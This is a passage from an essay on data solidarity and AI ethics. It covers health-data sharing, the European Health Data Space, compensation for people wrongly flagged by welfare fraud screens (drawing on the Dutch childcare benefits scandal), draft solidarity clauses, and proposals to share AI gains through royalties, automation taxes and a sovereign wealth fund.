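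Refusing to share data can affect other people as well. Fertility clinics use machine learning to help choose which embryo to transfer. Suppose a model has chosen embryos for 400 women and 56 of them, or 14%, have given birth. Without the model, 17% would have, so the model is doing harm. Researchers ask all 400 women for their records, but 100 of those whose treatment failed refuse because they do not want to revisit it. This leaves 56 births among 300 women, or nearly 19%, and the researchers conclude that the model works. Each refusal is understandable and makes almost no difference, but together they lead later patients to trust a harmful tool.

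In 2022, researchers called for "data solidarity" in embryo selection, arguing that clinics and hospitals had adopted machine learning too early, with mixed and sometimes harmful results. A woman who has finished her treatment gains nothing by adding her record to a common pool. Solidarity gives her a reason to add it anyway, since her own doctors relied on what they had learned from earlier patients.

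### Sharing the benefits and risks of data

The embryo researchers took their definition of data solidarity from Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues (2021), in *The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030*. Data solidarity is an approach to health data that protects individual rights, builds a culture of justice and equity, and ensures that the value of the data serves the public good. Kickbusch and colleagues want governments, research institutions and companies to state which public health goals they are collecting data for and to show how sharing it will improve people's health. They also discuss data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it and how to share the benefits.

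Prainsack and colleagues turned the idea into a more detailed programme. They treat solidarity as accepting burdens for others, and with data the main burden is risk. A patient who lets a hospital reuse her records accepts a small chance that someone will misuse them, and other patients benefit. They hold that society owes her something in return, so their programme combines public support for valuable uses of data, help for people who suffer harm, and a public share in commercial profits.

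Each use of data should be treated according to its public value and risks, whatever the type of data. The examples in this table are theirs.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| High public value | Support it: a hospital reuses de-identified urine samples for disease research | Reduce the risk or stop: an NGO studies former members of organised crime to help people report financial crimes |
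| Low public value | Allow it and share the profits: a clothing company tailors advertisements to customers' tastes | Ban it: a social media company encourages people who post hateful content to post more |

Consent does not change which category a use falls into. The social media company would have to stop the use even if every user had consented to it. This requirement protects people who never joined the site but become targets of the hate.

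Supporting valuable uses mostly means removing obstacles. Finland set up an authority, Findata, so that researchers no longer have to request health data from each organisation that holds it. Prainsack and colleagues like the idea but report long waits and fees of 250 to 3,000 euros per permit. They also object that Findata treats a company's application like a non-profit's.

They suggest addressing the profits by taxing large companies on uses like the clothing company's. They argue that such companies depend on schools, networks and other things the public paid for, which is close to Bourgeois's idea of a debt to society. A tax on data would be hard to design because a company can keep copies of the same data in several countries.

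### Estimating public value

The table requires a way to decide which box a use belongs in. Prainsack and colleagues say a use has significant public value if it will plausibly bring clear benefits to many people, society as a whole or future generations, and is unlikely to cause anyone significant and undue harm. They give more weight to benefits for underprivileged groups.

In *Data solidarity*, El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack (2025) present an online questionnaire called PLUTO that turns this definition into a score. Its 25 questions cover the organisation that wants to use the data, the benefits, the risks and the safeguards. Each scored answer changes either the benefit total or the risk total, and the two totals place the data use in one of the four boxes.

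The University of Vienna has published the points for each answer. A plausible benefit to people in poorer countries adds two points of benefit, and the lack of one subtracts two. A high likelihood of harm adds four points of risk, but an organisation can cancel those four points by including someone familiar with ethics in its risk assessment.

PLUTO also has no question about whether people agreed to the use of their data. The closest question is whether the organisation tells the public about the risks before it starts. Two hospitals that ran the same study would get the same score even if only one had asked its patients for consent. This omission stems from the view that consent is not enough to prevent harm, but that view doesn't require leaving consent out, since consent can matter even when it isn't enough.

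El-Sayed and colleagues call the tool a prototype, with weights that organisations can adjust, and concede that numbers cannot capture every aspect of a data use. Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025), who describe its design, stress that it should encourage critical reflection, and it seems well suited to that. El-Sayed and colleagues also suggest that regulators could refuse licences for uses with negative public value, but the scoring would have to be much harder to game for that purpose.

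### Compensation without proof of fault

The woman whose premium rises because of her brother's test would probably have no one to sue. Data protection law mainly protects the person the data came from, she may never find out which company passed the result on, and perhaps no one broke the law. *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity* (Prainsack and Buyx, 2016) proposed harm mitigation funds for people like her.

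Prainsack and colleagues develop the proposal into independent "harm mitigation bodies". People could turn to one even if the harm came from other people's data, and they would not have to prove that anyone had done wrong or directly caused their loss. The body would pay people who had suffered a financial loss and found no help elsewhere. It would also share what it learned from complaints so that organisations could prevent similar harm. Every organisation that controls data would contribute a percentage of its profits or, if it is a non-profit, of its funding.

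Their model is Vienna's patient advocate, a public office that helps patients free of charge when they suspect a mistake in their treatment. It obtains the hospital's files and tries to negotiate a settlement. If it cannot get one, or cannot sufficiently prove malpractice, it can pay the patient up to 100,000 euros. But Vienna's medical chamber has regularly denied the office access to files, and some other Austrian states cap payments at 20,000 euros.

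Harm mitigation bodies, like the indemnity to which Iside Oprandi was entitled after her son's vaccination, are a way for a group that benefits from a risky practice to look after the people it harms. Autonomy would not require this, since the woman's brother was free to share his test and the insurer did not need to deceive her.

Genuine claims are hard to recognise. If a bank turns a man down, he may suspect a model trained on other people's data, but the reason may just be his low income. Kickbusch and colleagues suggest requiring claimants to make a plausible case that they suffered substantial and undue harm. This standard seems workable for modest payments but less so for large ones. Charging every organisation the same percentage would also treat careful ones the same as careless ones, so it would make sense to raise the contribution for those that cause many justified complaints.

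Vienna's patient advocate has been particularly good at noticing when several patients complain about the same doctor. Braun and Hummel (2022), in *Data justice and data solidarity*, similarly argue that people may recognise an injustice only when they see that it is part of a pattern. Someone who is refused a loan may think nothing of it until she learns that people like her keep being refused. They take their idea of data justice from Linnet Taylor, who defines it as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated as a result of the data they produce. They think this standard achieves little unless people take up the concerns of those it overlooks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, North American data clearly showed that Black and Indigenous communities were suffering more, yet vaccine programmes often ignored this.

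Braun and Hummel also warn that solidarity can cause injustice. People used contact-tracing apps to protect one another, but in 2020 some people briefly worried that the police could use the data to investigate Black Lives Matter protesters. Braun and Hummel conclude that solidarity must meet standards of justice, as the example of vaccine hoarding also suggested.

### The European Health Data Space

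The European Union has tried to balance solidarity and autonomy in its regulation on the European Health Data Space. The regulation gives patients more control over the records that doctors use to treat them, and opens the same records to "secondary use", such as research, policy-making and the training of medical AI.

The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that a researcher who wants data for secondary use needs a permit from a national health data access body. The researcher does not have to ask each patient. Sharing is therefore the default, but patients can opt out, and their refusal can be set aside only in exceptional cases of overriding public interest. The regulation also forbids using the data to deny people insurance or raise their premiums, so an insurer could not use it to find the ten members with the inherited condition.

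Both sides have criticised the compromise. During the negotiations, industry representatives warned that an opt-out could cause "scientific damage", according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. In ICT&health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack argues that the law missed the chance to treat some health data as a public good, so technology companies can keep hoarding and selling it with little public return. The law advances parts of her own programme by making valuable uses easier and banning some harmful ones, but it does much less to share the profits.

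No one will be able to tell for some time how well the balance works. According to the European Commission's *What is the EHDS Regulation about*, the regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 but needs further acts with detailed rules before it can operate. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the main ones, and the rules on secondary use are due to apply to most data from March 2029. Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026) says the Commission published a draft on the cross-border infrastructure on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of that month. EFNA's *The European Health Data Space* warns that some member states are significantly behind and may need money to catch up.

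The opt-out still depends on national decisions. *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, 2026) gives national bodies advice that TEHDAS2, the EU-funded project behind the guideline, describes as non-binding. The project recommends that member states make opting out transparent, enforceable and easy. Whether they do so matters greatly, because a patient who has never heard of the opt-out has not chosen to share anything.

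### A good that people did not choose

The default in the European law illustrates a general objection to data solidarity, that it lets the state take people's data for a good they did not choose and then treat their failure to object as generosity. Prainsack and Buyx acknowledge that some people see solidarity as an attack on individual autonomy.

*A solidarity paradox* makes the objection more specific. Welfare states built large health registers because citizens were willing to support one another. Governments now want to use these registers in a global data economy for still undefined purposes, so people cannot tell who will benefit or which vulnerable people they are supposed to be helping. This is a serious problem if solidarity needs a bond that people know about. A patient whose records improve a foreign company's product without her knowledge is at most fulfilling a duty, like the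 reluctant member of a health fund.

*A solidarity paradox* also quotes a reply that solidarity is less open to abuse by those who want to push people into things, because it starts from what people already want and do for one another. That protection depends on somebody always checking what people want, and an opt-out system can run for years without anyone doing so.

Relational autonomy, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, provides a better reply. On this view, people become able to make their own decisions through their relationships with others, and continue to depend on those relationships. A woman deciding whether to let a model choose her embryo needs to know how often it succeeds, and she can only know this if other women have shared their records. Without those records she would be free to choose but have nothing to base her choice on, so data solidarity can support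 autonomy. This gives her a reason to contribute her own record later, but it does not show that anyone may take it from her. Relationships can also weaken autonomy, for instance if she agrees because she fears disappointing her doctor.

Axel Honneth connects solidarity and autonomy more closely, arguing in *The Struggle for Recognition* that the mutual recognition on which solidarity depends also allows people to realise themselves. A hospital that overrode its patients' refusals to share their records would treat them as a source of data, and they would have little reason to feel solidarity with it or with the people it helped. Honneth's account therefore rules out much of what the critics fear. It is also demanding for a patient who refuses, because she benefits from records others shared and gives them nothing in return. But if she refuses because the health system has treated people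 like her badly, the system has to earn her recognition first.

If autonomy includes the relationships and shared knowledge people need to make choices, it covers part of what solidarity requires, as a broad theory of justice does. Even then, autonomy does not settle who should pay when one person's free choice harms another.

### Who should decide

*Against data individualism* (2023) holds that data solidarity can increase the benefits of data in a health crisis without setting collective interests against individual rights. This is true of many uses of data, but not all. Braun and Hummel more realistically accept that a community's flourishing sometimes requires limits on an individual's, and vice versa. The women who did not want to revisit a failed treatment had a legitimate interest in being left alone, which conflicted with later patients' legitimate interest in finding out that the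 model was harmful.

Researchers can avoid some of these conflicts by asking for less data. Instead of handing over records, the clinics could have reported that 56 of 400 women gave birth, which would have given the researchers the rate of 14%. When ordinary research needs individual records, each person should normally have the final say over the use of her own. One refusal does very little harm to other people, while using a woman's records against her will may do her a good deal of harm, including the loss of her trust in her doctors.

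Parliaments should decide when patients' data can be used despite their refusal, because voters can remove them and because a company or research institute that wants the data has an interest in the decision. The Italian judges' conditions for compulsory vaccination would be a good starting point. A parliament could override refusals if the use protects other people's health, the risk to each patient is small, and anyone harmed receives compensation. Using the data to respond to an outbreak of a dangerous new virus might meet these conditions, but using it to improve a commercial product would not.

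An independent body then has to apply the law to particular requests, and it should include patients as well as doctors and data scientists. Public value depends partly on what people care about, and experts alone could easily overestimate how many patients share their enthusiasm for a new model.

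## What a solidarity principle would ask of developers and deployers

An engineer who reads in her company's ethics code that AI should promote solidarity still doesn't know what to do differently. To give her a duty, the code has to answer four questions:

1. Who owes the duty: the developer, the deployer, or the government that makes rules for both?
2. To whom do they owe it: only to users, or to everyone the system affects?
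3. What triggers it, so that doing nothing from then on counts as a breach?
4. How would anybody find a breach?

Many statements of the principle leave all four open. A draft glossary entry by Rutgers University's AI Ethics Lab, for example, describes solidarity as a commitment to protect vulnerable populations and the environment, promote inclusion and address inequities. It doesn't specify who pays for this, when, or how anyone could check. The Italian rule on vaccine injuries is much more specific, because the state owes the injured person an indemnity and a court can check whether it has paid.

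### From a value to a requirement

Rudschies asked whether designers could apply her five elements of solidarity to their work, and found the first three difficult. A diagnostic system in one hospital affects a fairly definite group of people, but a social media algorithm can affect people all over the world, and a system built for one purpose may later serve another. So designers can't list everyone they are supposed to share a bond with, and most of these people would not think of the designers as members of their group. The system itself can't be in solidarity with anyone, since it has no attitudes towards people. Rudschies compares this to trust in a machine, which is really trust in whoever designed and runs it.

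She concludes that solidarity is best understood as a perspective that guides designers' decisions. From the two remaining elements, motivation and duty, she derives three requirements:

- The system must not lead to violations of fundamental and human rights.
- It must not restrict people's opportunities to realise their life goals, and its designers must take account of the interests of everyone affected.
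- It must distribute harms and benefits justly.

The requirement about rights mostly repeats existing law. The one about life goals is too strong as it stands. Rudschies mentions systems that deny people loans, but every lender turns some applicants down, and a loan doesn't help someone who can't repay it. Designers would need to know which refusals are unacceptable.

The requirement about harms and benefits contains most of what is distinctive about solidarity, because Rudschies adds that better-off members should give up a benefit if it would put a heavier burden on more vulnerable ones. In her example, a system collects health data, and private insurers buy the data and charge higher premiums to people with genetic predispositions. Developers and deployers would have to rule out this use and forgo the income. In this case it is clear who has the duty, whom it protects and what triggers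 it, namely the sale. But Rudschies doesn't define a just distribution in general, and she points out that solidarity, unlike privacy, doesn't describe an end state that engineers could optimise for.

In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Evgeni Aizenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven turn values into norms and norms into requirements, the same steps that Mittelstadt describes. Each requirement exists "for the sake of" a norm, and each norm "for the sake of" a value. If designers choose a particular kind of encryption to keep data confidential, a critic can ask whether it does so in this case. The steps are not logical deductions, and people who share a value can still reject a norm based on it.

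Aizenberg and van den Hoven base their requirements for solidarity partly on the entitlement to social security benefits in Article 34 of the EU Charter. A statistical system classifies a person by comparing her data with a sample, without considering what it has meant for her to lose a job or raise a child alone. They therefore want room for discretion in individual cases, and the burden of proof to fall first on whoever operates the system. They discuss insurance, credit and policing, but these requirements suit a benefits office at least as well. An office that bore the burden of proof would have to show that a claim was false before it stopped paying. If its suspicion turned out to be wrong, public funds would have covered the cost of the delay instead of the claimant. Placing the burden of proof on the office is closer to solidarity than a right to an explanation, which the principle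 of autonomy already supports.

Their requirements about work also cost money. They consider public transport companies that could replace their buses with self-driving vehicles quickly, at a profit, or gradually, so that drivers have time to retrain. Suppose a company has 1,000 drivers and would save 30,000 euros a year for each one it replaced. If it replaces 200 at the start of each year instead of all of them at once, it pays for 2,000 more driver-years and gives up 60 million euros in savings. Anyone can check whether it keeps to the timetable. But a competitor that switched at once could undercut it, so the city that awards the bus contracts is better placed to impose the timetable than the company is to adopt it voluntarily.

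### Finding the people affected

The user of a fraud-detection system is a civil servant, but the people with the most to lose are benefit recipients and their families. Designers can list these people before they build anything. Rudschies warns that the list will fit only the intended purpose, so a deployer who later uses the system for something else needs a new list, and the developer may never hear of the change.

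Participatory design goes further by giving affected people a say in design decisions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven advise designers to stop and check that everyone still has a voice if some participants fall silent. Silence seems especially likely with a fraud screen, because recipients may not want to criticise the office that pays them. Designers also can't invite the honest people the screen will wrongly flag, because no one knows yet who they are.

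Participation also takes time, and Rudschies points out that clients may not want to pay for it. She describes a cheaper method from Shilton's study of computer engineers, who had to test their products on their own data. They decided that privacy mattered only after they saw how much the results revealed about their own lives. A benefits office could similarly ask its officials to put their own childcare paperwork through its fraud checks, and some of them would probably find a missing signature.

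The Council of Europe's *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* refer to two existing kinds of impact assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment and HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems from the point of view of human rights. An assessment for solidarity would list the gains and losses for each group separately, because an overall gain can hide a group that only loses. This would require data on who belongs to which group, which can itself put people at risk. For example, an office needs to record nationality to tell whether its system flags foreigners more often, but it might use that data against them.

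A ban on harmful reuse of data is simple to state but hard for a developer to enforce after a sale. It works best when the forbidden purpose is easy to recognise, such as setting insurance premiums. It works less well inside a government, where one department can give another a list of suspected fraudsters without selling it.

### Choosing between two models

Once developers have figures for each group, they may face a choice in which one group gains and another loses. Suppose a developer has two models for deciding applications from 100,000 people, of whom 90% belong to a majority and 10% to a minority.

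| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for the majority | 4% | 6% |
| Error rate for the minority | 20% | 10% |
| Errors among 90,000 majority applicants | 3,600 | 5,400 |
| Errors among 10,000 minority applicants | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All errors | 5,600 | 6,400 |
| Average error rate | 5.6% | 6.4% |

The worst-off-first rule selects model B, because it leaves the minority with an error rate of 10% instead of 20%. Model B spares 1,000 minority applicants an error but causes 1,800 more errors for the majority, so someone who counts every error equally will prefer model A. Someone will prefer B on balance only if they consider an error more than 1.8 times as bad when it affects a minority applicant as when it affects a majority applicant. That could be reasonable if the minority is poorer, or if the same people also suffer from the errors of other systems.

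The worst-off-first rule has no such exchange rate. If a model C got 9.9% of applications wrong in both groups, the rule would require the developer to choose it over B, even though C would spare only ten minority applicants an error and cause 3,510 more errors for the majority. Hardly anybody would want that. The rule also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Model B's 10% could be an average of 2% for half of the minority and 18% for the other half, and a developer who looked only at the minority as a whole would miss the difference.

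Before applying the rule, the developer should look for a better option. If she used model A for the majority and model B for the minority, there would be 4,600 errors, fewer than with either model alone. But the system would have to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently, which the law may forbid. She could also pay for more data about minority applicants to improve model A. This would probably be the best option for solidarity, because everyone could share the cost through a slightly higher price, whereas with model B the burden falls on the 1,800 people who get a wrong decision.

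### A screen for welfare fraud

A welfare office uses an AI system to decide whose claims to investigate. The system flags 2,000 people, of whom 400 are committing fraud. Catching them saves the office 4 million euros, or 10,000 euros per case. The other 1,600 have done nothing wrong, but the office stops their payments while it investigates, so they pay their rent late, borrow money and take days off work to find old documents. Each of them loses 500 euros, or 800,000 euros in total.

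In AI codes, fairness usually concerns who these 1,600 people are. Suppose that of about 100,000 honest recipients, 20,000 are foreign nationals and the rest are citizens, and that the system wrongly flags 800 people in each group. An honest foreigner then has a 4% risk of being wrongly flagged, and an honest citizen a 1% risk. The developer could adjust the system until the risk is 1.6% for both groups. It would then wrongly flag 320 foreigners and 1,280 citizens. This would remove a serious injustice, but 1,600 people would still lose 500 euros each.

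Autonomy requires the office to tell people that a system selected them, explain why and give them a real chance to object. Asking for their consent beforehand would achieve little, because they need the benefit and can't really refuse. A quick and honest procedure would reduce the losses, since a woman who can clear up a misunderstanding in two days won't fall behind with her rent. But if clearing it up takes two months, autonomy gives her no clear claim to the 500 euros.

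Solidarity requires the people who gain from the screen to share the losses of those it harms by mistake. Taxpayers and other recipients gain when the scheme pays out less to fraudsters, while each honest recipient who is investigated loses out for their benefit. The office should therefore pay the 1,600 people their 800,000 euros out of the 4 million, keeping 3.2 million. Harm mitigation funds for data use follow the same idea, but here the office already knows whom it investigated, so nobody would have to discover the harm and apply for help.

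Compensation would also change whom the office investigates. Suppose an investigation costs 100 euros in staff time, and let p be the probability that a particular person is committing fraud. Without compensation, the office gains on average from investigating if 10,000 × p is more than 100, so it will investigate anyone with a probability above 1%. If it also has to pay 500 euros to each honest person, it gains only if

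10,000 × p > 100 + 500 × (1 − p),

which means that p has to be above 5.7%. The office would lose money by investigating people with a probability between 1% and 5.7%, and would have a reason to leave them alone. It would have a similar reason to keep paying people during the investigation, because this reduces the loss for which it has to compensate them.

The office could also drop the system and choose people at random, which would spread the burden of investigation evenly. But if 2% of recipients commit fraud, 2,000 random investigations would find only about 40 of them and save 400,000 euros, while 1,960 honest people would lose a total of 980,000 euros. Random selection therefore makes sense only if an investigation does hardly any harm.

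Fairness in the broad sense also supports the compensation, as it did for vaccine injuries, but a developer who follows the usual fairness requirement would only compare error rates between groups.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, investigations into childcare benefits cost many families far more than 500 euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to score how likely applications were to be inaccurate. The model learned from experience, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials could not see why it had given someone a high score. The authorities suspended the benefits of parents it selected and asked them for more evidence, but often would not tell them what was missing.

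The Dutch authorities could treat a parent as a fraudster over a missing signature. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), parents had to pay back all the childcare benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes. Social workers removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The government fell over the scandal in 2021.

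Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Much of the damage came from the harsh repayment rules, which existed before the model. A more accurate model would have identified parents with missing signatures more reliably, but those parents would still have had to repay everything. Better design could therefore have prevented only part of the harm.

The authorities had to prove that fraud detection was efficient by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its costs. This made things worse, because it gave them a reason to take as much as possible whether or not the accusations were true. The proposal to pay compensation out of savings has a similar problem. It would give an office a motive to recover more and to deny that it flagged anyone wrongly, so somebody outside the office should decide disputed claims.

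By the end of 2025, the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. About 60% of them received the minimum of 30,000 euros, and the average was about 40,400. The payments totalled just over 1.7 billion euros, a quarter of the 6.9 billion spent by then on the whole recovery operation, which also covers parents' debts, other support and claims for additional damage. If the 1,600 people in the example had needed 40,400 euros each, the bill would have been about 65 million, or 16 times what the screen saved. An average loss of 2,500 euros would be enough to cancel the savings.

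The money comes from the general budget, so Dutch taxpayers share the losses. This is a kind of solidarity, but it puts little pressure on the people who made the decisions. Fines have the same weakness. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for processing data on applicants' dual nationality that it should have deleted. Andre Walter of the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that this was taxpayers' money and would flow back into the budget that finances the administration. The case also shows why an assessment by group needs care. An independent auditor could keep nationality data to check the system, without giving access to the officials who decide on benefits.

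The government has also failed to pay victims on time. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, puts the number of claims for additional damage at more than 20,000, with about 26,000 expected. The government wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. In September, the foundation that handles most of them was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and the agency had missed 14,083 of these deadlines. The Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), a notice from the country's highest administrative court, states that the court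 cannot determine a realistic deadline for claims for actual damage and will keep giving the agency two weeks each time.

The state may also have paid many people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The state had accepted that these parents never got a letter warning them before their benefits stopped, although records suggested that many did. At 30,000 euros or more each, the mistake would have cost at least 600 million euros. The state secretary responsible calls the report incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how parents replied. She also refuses to reassess everyone, because the state had promised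 parents that they could keep the money.

Nobody can settle this dispute without reassessing the files. But stricter tests also lead to mistakes. The first assessment rejected 14,805 parents who were recognised as victims after a fuller one. Any compensation scheme will pay some people who lost nothing or reject some who lost a lot, and probably both. These mistakes cost much less if the office pays 500 euros within weeks than if the state pays 30,000 euros several years later.

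It is still unclear whom the state must compensate. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. A week later, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The children had never applied for a benefit, so a list of the system's users and applicants would have left them out.

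### Engineers without a mandate

A developer could answer that none of this is for her to decide, because she wasn't elected to settle political questions such as whether the state should pay 800,000 euros to people it wrongly suspected or whether the majority should accept 1,800 more errors. Rudschies largely agrees. She thinks engineers lack the training and legitimacy to make such decisions alone, and that society has to make them collectively, although constitutions and courts have already settled some of them.

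Engineers can't avoid these choices, because choosing model A is as political as choosing model B, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide. An engineer who quietly replaced A with B would impose 1,800 wrong decisions on people who had no say. She should show the figures for both groups to someone who has the authority to choose, and keep a record of the answer.

The objection therefore counts against some duties much more than others. A developer needs no mandate to measure and report error rates by group, and a private deployer needs none to spend its own money on people it has wrongly flagged. A legislature should decide what a public office pays and whether the office may use such a system at all, though an engineer can still refuse to build one. Aizenberg and van den Hoven expect that in some cases no design will satisfy the norms, and that the responsible decision will then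 be not to use AI.

Elected politicians don't always use their mandate to protect people. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) attributes the persistence of risk profiling partly to political pressure to tackle fraud. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a Dutch state commission urged the government in May 2026 to stop such profiling. One of the commission's examples was the student finance agency, whose fraud checks disproportionately targeted students with a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reported the same month that the test would remain voluntary. Where such tests are voluntary, a code that commits a deployer to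 publish figures by group adds a requirement that the law lacks.

### A sample clause

A solidarity clause for fraud screens might read as follows:

> A deployer that uses an AI system to select people for investigation must compensate every selected person who has done nothing wrong. It must pay within eight weeks, out of the money the system saves, without asking for proof that it was at fault. Every year it must publish the system's gains and losses for each group affected. The developer must supply the error rates needed for this.

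The clause answers the four questions. In the example, the office would owe 1,600 people a total of 800,000 euros. An auditor could find a breach by comparing the number of investigations that found no fraud with the number of payments.

The Dutch case reveals several faults in the wording. A parent who forgot a signature had done something wrong, at least in the eyes of the tax authorities, so the clause would have given her nothing. It would have given her children nothing either, because the model had not selected them. The savings would also run out just when the harm was greatest. And an office could escape the duty by never closing an investigation. A better version would be:

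If a deployer uses an AI system to select people for investigation and does not establish deliberate fraud within six months, it must compensate everyone who suffered a loss because of the investigation, including family members. It must pay within eight weeks, from the money the system has saved and, if that is not enough, from its own budget. Nobody has to prove the deployer was at fault, and an independent body decides disputed claims. Every year the deployer must publish the system's gains and losses for each group affected, using error rates that the developer must supply.

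Some fraudsters would profit from this. If investigators could prove only 300 of the 400 frauds, the office would owe up to 50,000 euros to the other 100 people. That seems acceptable if it spares 1,600 honest people from having to prove their innocence. Parents who had received too much by mistake would still have to return the excess, since the clause covers only what they lost through the investigation.

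The clause does not help the woman an insurer turns away because of an accurate prediction of cancer. The drafters could extend it to every loss that an AI decision causes, but a bank would then have to compensate every applicant it rightly refused a loan. Insurance needs its own rule against using predictions to split risk pools. Solidarity may therefore require separate clauses for different kinds of system, which would be hard to fit into a general code for all AI.

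Limiting the clause to AI also seems odd. A person whom an official picks for investigation on a hunch loses the same 500 euros and has just as good a claim to get it back. An office could also avoid the clause by returning to hunches. Such a rule belongs naturally in benefits law, where it would apply however the office chooses whom to investigate. Until a legislature passes one, a deployer could adopt the clause in its own code and extend it to the people its staff select by hand.

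## Sharing the gains and losses from AI

A welfare office can compensate the people its own screening system harms. But if translation agencies stop hiring because AI has become good enough, no single system or company has caused a young translator to miss out on her first job. Luengo-Oroz was mainly concerned with losses like hers, which many systems cause together. His letter suggests four ways to share gains and losses but leaves some details open, so parts of this table are only the most natural reading of it.

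| | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | Companies that use a model | People whose data trained it | Each use of the model |
| Taxes on robots or automation | Companies that automate | Whoever the government supports | Automating work |
| Open models | The developer or its funders | Anyone able to run them | Release of the model |
| Help in "global AI emergencies" | Other countries | The country in crisis | Declaration of an emergency |

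### Royalties

*Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* gives an example in which doctors who teach a model to diagnose a disease receive money whenever somebody uses it for a diagnosis. This could work. Suppose 50 doctors label the images for a skin cancer detector, and hospitals pay 10 cents per diagnosis, which the doctors share equally. A million diagnoses a year would bring in 100,000 euros, or 2,000 per doctor.

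Luengo-Oroz wants the same for people whose writing trained a text generator, but nobody can reliably say whose sentences contributed to a particular article. A company could instead set aside a fixed share of its revenue for all of them. If it set aside 5% of 10 billion euros in annual revenue and 100 million people had written the training text, they would get an average of 5 euros each per year. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on what people mean when they call for AI to be democratic, leaves open whether and how such people should get further payment as a model continues to produce value after training.

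Royalties reward contribution, however a company calculates them. A bestselling novelist would get more than an unemployed translator who once wrote three manuals, and a farmer who has never published anything would get nothing. Because royalties vary with what each person contributed, they fit fairness better than solidarity, which would direct the money to people who need it. This isn't an argument against paying royalties, because if the translator has earned the money, she shouldn't have to depend on anybody's sense of community to get it.

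Bourgeois's idea of a debt to society instead gives a reason to tax companies that profit from language models. Much of a model's value comes from knowledge that people built up over centuries. Most of those people are dead, so the companies can only repay society as a whole.

### Taxes on automation

Automation can weaken existing solidarity. The warehouse worker's health fund gets its money from wages. If she and 99 colleagues each contribute 3,000 euros a year and robots replace 40 of them, the fund loses 120,000 euros a year, but those 40 people still fall ill as often. The other members have to pay more or accept less, while the owner of the warehouse keeps the savings. A yearly tax of 3,000 euros for each replaced job would close the gap.

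It is hard to define what should trigger the payment. A competitor that opens a new warehouse with robots from the first day replaces nobody, so it would pay nothing. Software is harder still, because a tax office can't tell how many clerks a program has replaced, and may have to decide whether a spreadsheet counts. OpenAI included taxes on automated labour in a policy paper that The Next Web (2026) summarised in April. It would be simpler to collect contributions to the health fund from profits as well as wages, because the owner would then pay more as his profits grew and nobody would have to define a robot.

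Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed something similar on a larger scale. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would have governments tax "relevant companies" or raise the capital gains tax to pay for a universal basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). The warehouse owner would pay the capital gains tax when he sold his shares, but he would not pay a tax on AI companies, because he only buys their products. A basic income goes to rich and poor alike, but it can still redistribute money according to need if the rich pay more in tax than they get back.

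### Public ownership

Some politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. AI companies would owe a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with annual sales above $200 million.

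*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises everyone in America more than $1,000 a year to start with. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, shared among about 340 million people. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends to all their shareholders for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies do not currently make a profit. His office also says that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses, not the government. The bill does rule out bailouts, but the public would still lose $3.5 trillion if share prices halved.

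Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". This is close to Bourgeois's argument, and it supports sharing the gains more widely than the bill would. Nobody outside the United States, where only about 4% of humanity lives, would receive a dividend.

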